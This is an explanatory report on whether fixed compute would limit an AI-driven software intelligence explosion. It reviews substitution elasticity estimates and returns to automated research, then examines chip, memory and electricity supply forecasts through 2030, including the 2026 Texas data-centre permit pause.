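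The LessWrong commenter who disputes Josephson's argument still guesses that algorithms would improve only about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. That implies an elasticity of around 0.4, so discovery would depend substantially, but less than proportionally, on experimental compute.

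## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed compute

That guess assumes the number of human researchers stays the same. If AI systems did the research, a developer could have far more researchers than it could hire, and they might make up for a shortage of chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for software-only acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up through better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these researchers find still better algorithms. The simulation in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* models this loop, with research labour growing in proportion to software quality while experimental compute stays constant.

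Sceptics doubt that the loop would keep going, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully and waste less compute. But once every chip is running the best available experiment, more researchers add nothing. New ideas also become harder to find, so a fixed number of experiments would yield smaller and smaller improvements.

### The speed limit from fixed compute

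The CES function can put a number on this doubt. Let Y be the pace of algorithmic progress, K experimental compute and L research labour, in units that make all three equal to 1 today. If K stays at 1 while L grows, the function becomes

Y = [α + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on compute. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

Y_max = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this is (1/2)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32, so even unlimited research labour would make progress only about 30 times faster. The table shows the speed-up at other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

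| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

Forethought, whose note on compute bottlenecks sets out the calculation, reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up in progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times. Forethought judges that a slightly negative ρ matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This understates the effect, because with a thousand times more labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

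The weight on compute matters as much as ρ. If compute had a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the limit at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 8. With a weight of one third, it would rise to 243.

With compute fixed, a thirtyfold speed-up would bring a large burst of progress, but it wouldn't last if ideas kept getting harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If labour suddenly became unlimited and research ran at 32 times today's pace, efficiency would rise about 36-fold in the first year. It would only double in the second year and grow by half in the third, both slower than today's tripling.

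Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, it puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent. The burst in the example is far below that threshold, so the estimate depends on ρ being closer to zero, on much better returns to research, or on something the simple calculation leaves out.

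### Objections to the limit

Forethought points out that the estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Economists have not tested the formula on anything close to a thousandfold or millionfold increase in labour. The limit it gives is therefore unreliable, but it could be too high as well as too low, because a shortage of chips could hold back research sooner than the formula predicts.

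Economists' estimates also measure labour by the number of workers, whereas AI systems doing research could become more skilled and think faster. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a calculation based only on headcount leaves out a large effect.

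Another objection is that better algorithms can let the same chips run more experiments. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to carry out an experiment. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research output doubles, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears as long as better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for both at the same rate.

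A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, so experiments have to grow as methods improve and developers train more capable models. Forethought answers that researchers might extrapolate from much smaller experiments. It adds that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips. This is reasonable evidence against a strict limit, although some of that progress may have come from scale-dependent methods whose benefits appeared simply because training runs got larger.

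One reply to the note is a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The company would surely make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if worse researchers slowed AI down that much but better ones could hardly speed it up. The CES function implies this coincidence. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a company with a hundredth of today's labour would be about 26 times slower, while one with a hundred times today's labour would be only 4 times faster.

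A sceptic can accept the coincidence and say that the slow company would have more chips than it could use. Real AI researchers do ask for more compute, so compute is already scarce for them. But more compute would probably still be of some use to the slow company, which could search automatically through many designs or run every test at a larger scale.

The same critic also notes that compute for experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the critic argues, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and developers should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. Instead, they have spent heavily on it. The sceptic's best answer is again to count near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less than the amount of raw compute.

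Forethought estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds a speed limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. It bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the software. These are sensible reasons to expect more flexibility than in a factory, but they are judgments rather than measurements of ρ.

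### Evidence from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute.

Their method relies on how cost-minimising companies respond to prices:

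ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. An elasticity σ below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ. If σ is above 1, compute and labour can easily replace each other.

In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and developers increased compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. They therefore spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute and labour had been poor substitutes, that share should have fallen.

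The second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments,

E = x × K / T

where T is training compute and x allows for lessons that researchers can draw from smaller experiments. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers nevertheless spent a growing share on such experiments, as they would if labour couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and labour have to grow in fixed proportion.

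| Data or method | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. However, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it, though the margin of error around 0.89 includes 1. How they calculate compute prices can therefore determine whether even the baseline model shows easy substitution.

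The near-frontier result has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes K/T constant, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge the result could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed a lot.

They also give a reason to doubt the baseline model. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The study shows that research labour's ability to make up for fixed compute depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models, but its data are too weak to settle this.

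### When the loop sustains itself

Even without a ceiling, more labour may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures the return to research by how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research inputs double. If efficiency also doubles, the return is 1. A loop driven only by better algorithms needs a return above 1 to keep accelerating. Below 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires.

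Their central estimates of the return for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which use published papers to measure research inputs, are all above 1. If OpenAI's staff and compute are used as the measure instead, their figures imply a return of about 0.96. These estimates assume that all research inputs grow. If compute stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds in a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the return to a third, which puts all of the central estimates below 1.

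Forethought, by contrast, considers returns comfortably high enough if ρ is zero. Much of the disagreement could be about how much compute experiments need. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for useful experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour, both inputs grow and the return isn't cut to a third. Ho and Whitfill also warn that their data leave out academic research that companies draw on. Including it would probably raise the estimated returns, because academic resources have grown more slowly.

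Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining loop as a product of three effects:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third effect at 6.5, the elasticity of capability they derive from the ECI. For progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human labour, the middle effect would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

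Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent a point, compounded. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

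This estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gain, and faster engineers don't speed up experiments to the same degree. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per ECI point. The figures also don't match exactly, because the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

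However, the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points can understate the effect of the newest models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees later estimated a 12-fold gain. This is weak evidence, but a gain of that size would meet the threshold if the newer model were no more than seven ECI points better than Mythos Preview.

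The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, and replacing only the threefold figure with one of them changes the threshold greatly.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain in research productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training at small scale) | 42% |
| 3-fold (their main assumption) | 15% |
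| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining, so the comparison of 9 and 15 per cent is weak evidence that it isn't. The comparison is more useful for showing what researchers would need to measure.

Even a loop that met the condition might produce only a temporary spurt of progress, because AI could get very good at improving one part of training while leaving another part alone. If the two parts use equal amounts of compute, cutting the first part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs.

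A METR experiment supports this concern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers have worked to optimise. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they may not apply to newer models or to research with more room for discovery. But they show that more AI labour of the same quality can stop being useful quite early.

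### Whether fixed chips can supply enough AI labour

Arguments about unlimited labour are also incomplete, because AI systems that do research need chips to run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether a fixed stock of inference compute could run enough of them. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

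Neither can replace the other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do some essential tasks, human researchers hold everything up. Research output can't exceed

L / (1−a)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour, a the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour raises output at most about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 per cent.

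If AI instead learns to do more tasks without needing less compute for each one, the same compute has to be spread across more work. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 4,000. Its total output can't exceed that of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do.

For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency and capability must each have a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates these returns by comparing growth in efficiency and capability with growth in research staff. He measures efficiency partly by how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen. For capability, he combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths, and assumes that AI automates all research tasks up to the length of its horizon.

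| | Main estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The share of simulations that produced an explosion rose from zero in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

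The capability estimate looks too optimistic. In the main calibration, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still requires people. If this rule already held for the horizons of 2025, AI would have taken over almost nine tenths of the remaining human work in the nine months when METR's horizon rose more than fivefold. That is hard to reconcile with the much shorter horizons that Naam calculated for work at OpenAI and Google.

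Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, as he acknowledges, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would limit what all this AI labour could achieve. If fixed experimental compute cut the return on efficiency to a third of its value, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36. The model is better evidence that fixed inference compute might be a separate limit, even if experiments needed no compute.

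### What developers report about their own research

Developers have published the following figures on how much AI helps their research. All are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them as indirect evidence of the feedback loop.

| Developer | Self-reported result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview's choices in research beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025 |
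| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on AI coding inside the company grew 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |

Anthropic's figure on research decisions is the most relevant to fixed compute. If AI can choose experiments better than people can, a developer needs fewer experiments to make the same progress. But winning 64 per cent of comparisons doesn't show how much compute the better choices saved. Lines of code are a poorer measure, because AI can write a lot of code without bringing researchers closer to a better model.

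OpenAI's figure suggests that it values AI labour, since it could have used those chips for experiments. How much the figure matters depends on the starting share of research compute, which Cunningham and colleagues don't have. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have little effect on the total, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would transform how OpenAI does research.

Employees may also overestimate their gains. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's engineers. Even accurate figures would come from companies whose compute was growing quickly, so they can show that AI speeds up research when chips are also becoming more plentiful, but not that it would do so without more chips.

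The 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's employees is also far above the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured in the company's progress. Much of the gap could be due to a shortage of experimental compute, exaggerated estimates, or work that more labour can't speed up, such as long training runs.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill, like Cunningham and colleagues, want developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute. The amounts would have to differ widely to reveal much. In the CES table, ten times more labour raises the pace 2.4-fold with ρ = −0.4 and 3.2-fold with ρ = 0, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide that difference. With a thousand times more labour, the predicted increases are about 5-fold and 32-fold. A developer could create the same ratio of labour to compute more cheaply by giving some teams a thousandth of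 the usual compute. Their progress should then fall to about 0.5 per cent of its normal pace with ρ = −0.4 and to about 3 per cent with ρ = 0.

Such a test would also need to establish whether experiments must grow with the largest models, because Whitfill and Wu's two results differ on this point. Researchers could develop methods using only small runs, then check how many still help at much larger scales. Abundant labour could replace a great deal of compute if most do, but if most fail, fixed compute will limit research however many AI researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill point out that the final check requires a training run of the largest size, which only a few companies can afford.

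Developers could narrow the uncertainty sooner by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues want figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies and how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and inference. Tadepalli needs to know how quickly leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Anthropic has come closest to measuring automation task by task. It sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But it published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the tasks that still need people are delaying the rest.

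## How fast chips, memory and electricity can be added

Research on a fixed stock of chips is still a thought experiment, because the world's stock has kept growing quickly. Supply studies estimate how long that growth can last from what chip factories, memory makers and power companies can deliver.

### How a supply study works

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a detailed study of whether a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be technically possible by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

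The researchers estimated how large a run each of four inputs would allow, then looked for the lowest:

C_max = min(C_power, C_chips, C_data, C_latency)

This is another fixed-proportions function. The last column of the table shows how many years it would take to get from the low end of each range to the high end at fourfold growth per year.

| Input | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | Width of the range |
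|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 3.3 years |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.8 years |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 5.9 years |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2.5 years |

For electricity, Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity and assumed it would grow 15 per cent a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. It expected websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses to need 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied developer might have a third of that, or 10 GW, and use 80 per cent of its share, or about 8 GW, for one training run.

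That central estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rate because it starts from the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10 per cent a year, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, compared with nearly 60 GW if it grew 20 per cent a year.

Epoch AI also calculated how much power the run would need. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, required 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

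Epoch AI based its chip estimate mainly on the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it expected to allow production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Its central estimate, after subtracting chips that would go to competitors or serve customers, was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, over 30 times more than the largest known training sets. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times more text should also make the model 30 times larger, so training would take 900 times more compute. Images and video could extend the supply, but nobody knew how much they would teach a language model, which is why Epoch's range for data is so wide. Epoch left out text generated by AI models.

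Latency limits the speed of training. A model learns in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Signals take a minimum time to pass through the model's layers and between chips, so a nine-month run can fit only so many steps. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some point the extra data helps very little.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the next. The existing trend of fourfold annual growth could therefore continue until 2030, with little room to spare. That date is very uncertain, because the same growth would reach the limit in late 2028 if electricity supply were at the bottom of its estimated range and in early 2032 if it were at the top.

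The study estimates a ceiling. It leaves open whether companies would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How the forecast has held up

The assumptions can be checked against two years of later figures. Some come from other work by Epoch AI. The rest come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with forecasts by Epoch AI, and from techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which relays estimates by the market research firm TrendForce.

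| | Implied by the 2024 study | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing power of new chips | 1.9 to 2.9 times a year | About 2.5 times a year |
| TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 | About 87,000 wafers a month | 120,000 to 140,000 (projected) |
| Power of the largest single site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | About 1.1 GW by mid-2026 |
| US power capacity for AI in 2030 | About 30 GW | Over 50 GW (2025 forecast) |
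| Largest training run by mid-2026 | About 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

Physical supply has met or exceeded the study's assumptions. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, was ahead of the trend when it appeared, but a year later no larger run was publicly known. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a larger run may exist.

Developers also put a much smaller share of the world's AI chips into one training run than the roughly 26 per cent that the study assumed was possible. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study commissioned by Google DeepMind, a leading run uses about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while it lasts. A tenth of the chips provides a tenth of the compute, which amounts to a delay of about 20 months if training compute grows fourfold a year. Most of the remaining chips serve customers, run experiments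 or belong to companies that don't train leading models. Chip supply has therefore been far from limiting the size of a single run, even while developers complained that they were short of compute overall.

Data has been less of an obstacle than the low end of the estimates for it suggested. *AI in 2030* argues that developers can increasingly use compute to produce training data, because reasoning models learn from solutions they generate themselves.

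### Growth in chips and data centres

The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. That growth may be slowing, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its newest generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

If total sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to about 780 million by the end of 2029. A 26 per cent share of that is about 200 million, twice the 2024 study's central estimate for one training run. If chips got 44 per cent faster each year, as the study assumed, manufacturers would have to make about 74 per cent more of them every year to sustain this growth.

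Training compute can't outgrow the stock of chips forever. *AI in 2030* projects that installed chip capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest training runs 4- to 5-fold. If the largest run started at 2.5 per cent of capacity and grew 4.5-fold a year, it would need a quarter of the world's AI chips after about three and a half years and all of them after five and a half. The historical trend in training compute would have to slow around 2030 unless chip production sped up a great deal.

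The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 took the lead in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus site held it in May 2026 with 760,000. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026.

Companies' plans for larger sites imply slower growth after that. Under these plans, the record would rise to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site, doubling about every ten months. Companies could still announce a larger site or finish these late.

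The electrical power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster, so the amount obtained from each watt has risen by roughly 40 per cent a year, compared with the 28 per cent a year from better chips assumed in the 2024 study. Electricity has therefore been a looser limit than it would have been without more efficient hardware.

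### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Packaging held back AI chip production most in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers took nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its advanced packaging, in that period. TSMC responded by expanding its monthly capacity from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. TrendForce expects capacity to nearly double again in 2026, and the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20 per cent early in the year to about 10 per cent at the end.

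Other suppliers may also add packaging capacity. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) argues that there is an opening for alternatives to TSMC's packaging method because that method is short of capacity and its defects are expensive. Intel is offering its own packaging, EMIB.

Memory became harder to get as packaging shortages eased. Chip designers needed more chips, and more memory for each one. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the older H200, so replacing H200s with twice as many B300s takes about four times the memory. The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Its share of their component spending rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

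SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make practically all of this memory, and by May 2026 they had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

Memory makers may build less than their customers want, even when demand is high. A new production line needs a large investment and specialised staff, and it has to stay busy for years to pay for itself. If demand for AI fell soon after a line opened, customers could stop ordering and leave the manufacturer with an underused line. Some major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines and for the machines that print circuits onto its wafers. They would then carry part of the risk, which suggests they want more memory than SK Hynix would build on its own.

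TSMC also expanded its factories cautiously from 2014 to 2023. Its capital spending grew about 15 per cent a year and its wafer capacity only 8 per cent. The 2024 study estimated that even if spending grew 50 per cent a year, wafer capacity would grow by just 27 per cent.

Memory makers can increase HBM supply more quickly by converting lines that produce ordinary computer memory. Much of the growth in HBM supply in 2024 came from these conversions. They can't continue indefinitely, because every converted line leaves less memory for other computers and fewer lines to convert.

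Even so, the HBM market has outgrown forecasts made in 2024. That year, SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 60 per cent a year, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45 per cent a year. Micron later put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a rise of 94 per cent, though higher prices may explain some of the increase.

Logic dies could become the next serious shortage, because Rubin and other new chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. AI chip designers can at first get many more dies by outbidding the makers of phone and computer processors, which still used most of the dies in 2025. In the most extreme case the 2024 study considered, TSMC would devote all its most advanced factories to AI, making the largest possible training run about ten times larger.

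### How much electricity AI needs

In August 2025, a leading training run needed 100 to 150 MW, according to EPRI. xAI's Memphis cluster, at the top of that range, accounted for about 5 per cent of the local utility's peak demand. EPRI projected that the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and over 4 GW by 2030.

It calculated the growth in power from three other trends:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

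EPRI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, that hardware would become 33 to 52 per cent more efficient each year, and that training runs would get 10 to 20 per cent longer each year. The power needed for a training run would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The historical rate was lower, at 2.2-fold, because runs were lengthening by 25 to 50 per cent a year, which spread the work over more time. Leading runs now last more than 100 days, and a developer that trained for much longer would risk finishing with outdated methods.

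EPRI's forecast depends on its assumption about compute. If the compute used in the largest runs grew threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, their power demand would grow only 1.6- to 2.1-fold a year, and the largest run would need far less power than EPRI projects.

EPRI estimated total US power capacity for AI at 5 GW in 2025 and over 50 GW by 2030. According to Epoch AI, AI worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York state. Chips account for only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of more than 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 GW, excluding servers and cooling.

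These amounts are small compared with the world's electricity supply. *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use 1.2 per cent of it in 2030 if current trends continue, though it says elsewhere that the share could easily exceed 2 per cent. It also cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection of about 2 per cent for electric vehicles. The world can generate enough electricity for AI, but getting gigawatts to one place within two years is harder.

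### Why power is slow to arrive

Developers can afford to pay a lot for electricity. In the 2024 study, H100 chips cost about $17,000 for every kilowatt they need, while a gas power plant costs between $900 and $2,500 a kilowatt. If a plant at the top of that range doubled in price, the combined cost of chips and plant would rise by only about 13 per cent. Electricity will take up more of the budget as chips get cheaper relative to the power they use, but Epoch AI expected it to cost only 40 per cent as much as the chips in 2030.

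Time limits new electricity supply more than money does. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but new power plants in the US waited about five years on average to connect to the grid, and new transmission lines took about ten. Transformers, which change the voltage so that customers can use the power, took up to two years to arrive.

Some developers avoid the wait by building next to a power plant. Amazon bought a campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to take up to 960 MW directly. Other utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the federal regulator rejected the plant owner's request to send more power directly, and that Amazon pays for delivery like any other customer under a restructured deal.

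Texas regulators approved a similar arrangement in May 2026 for a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant. The campus must reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes when the grid operator asks. This condition lets a grid serve more data centres without building extra capacity for the few hours of highest demand, but their grid supply is occasionally interrupted.

Other developers build their own gas plants instead of using the grid, but they then depend on the supply of turbines and pipelines. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a round-up of press coverage, reports that Oracle issued a force majeure notice after state regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for its Project Jupiter. Such a notice protects a firm when events outside its control stop it from meeting a contract.

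Local opposition has delayed other projects. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review, and permits have held up a Microsoft project in Michigan. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* links to a report that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications. The county is in Northern Virginia, the largest data centre hub in the US. The 2024 study projected that capacity there would double to about 10 GW by 2030.

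Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data centre capacity may be built in the near term. Many of those plans were never firm, so the estimate doesn't imply that capacity will grow only half as fast as the industry needs.

### The Texas pause

A list of plans can be a very misleading guide to what will be built. In Texas, large customers' requests to join the state's main grid totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024. By June 2026 they totalled 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to McEntush. The 2026 total is over five times the most power the grid has ever delivered, and about nine times what EPRI expects AI to need in the whole US in 2030.

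Developers often apply for grid connections at several sites for one project, or before they have a customer. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the head of Texas's utility commission said much of the demand would never arrive. But the grid operator, ERCOT, can't easily tell which projects are real, and households could end up paying for power lines that nobody uses. A 2025 state law therefore requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and prove that they control a site.

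In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, delayed its first joint review of large projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). New grid connections were to wait until the audit was finished. Walton reported later that month that ERCOT aimed to finish it by December and had warned that the pause could affect its long-term demand forecast (2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

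On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. His order set no end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*.

The halt on permits lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings, which are due on 10 December according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. A new halt is possible, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, promised during her campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

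The pause had little visible effect on the compute available in 2026 because projects already under construction continued. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November. The pause could have a greater effect on projects due to open in 2028.

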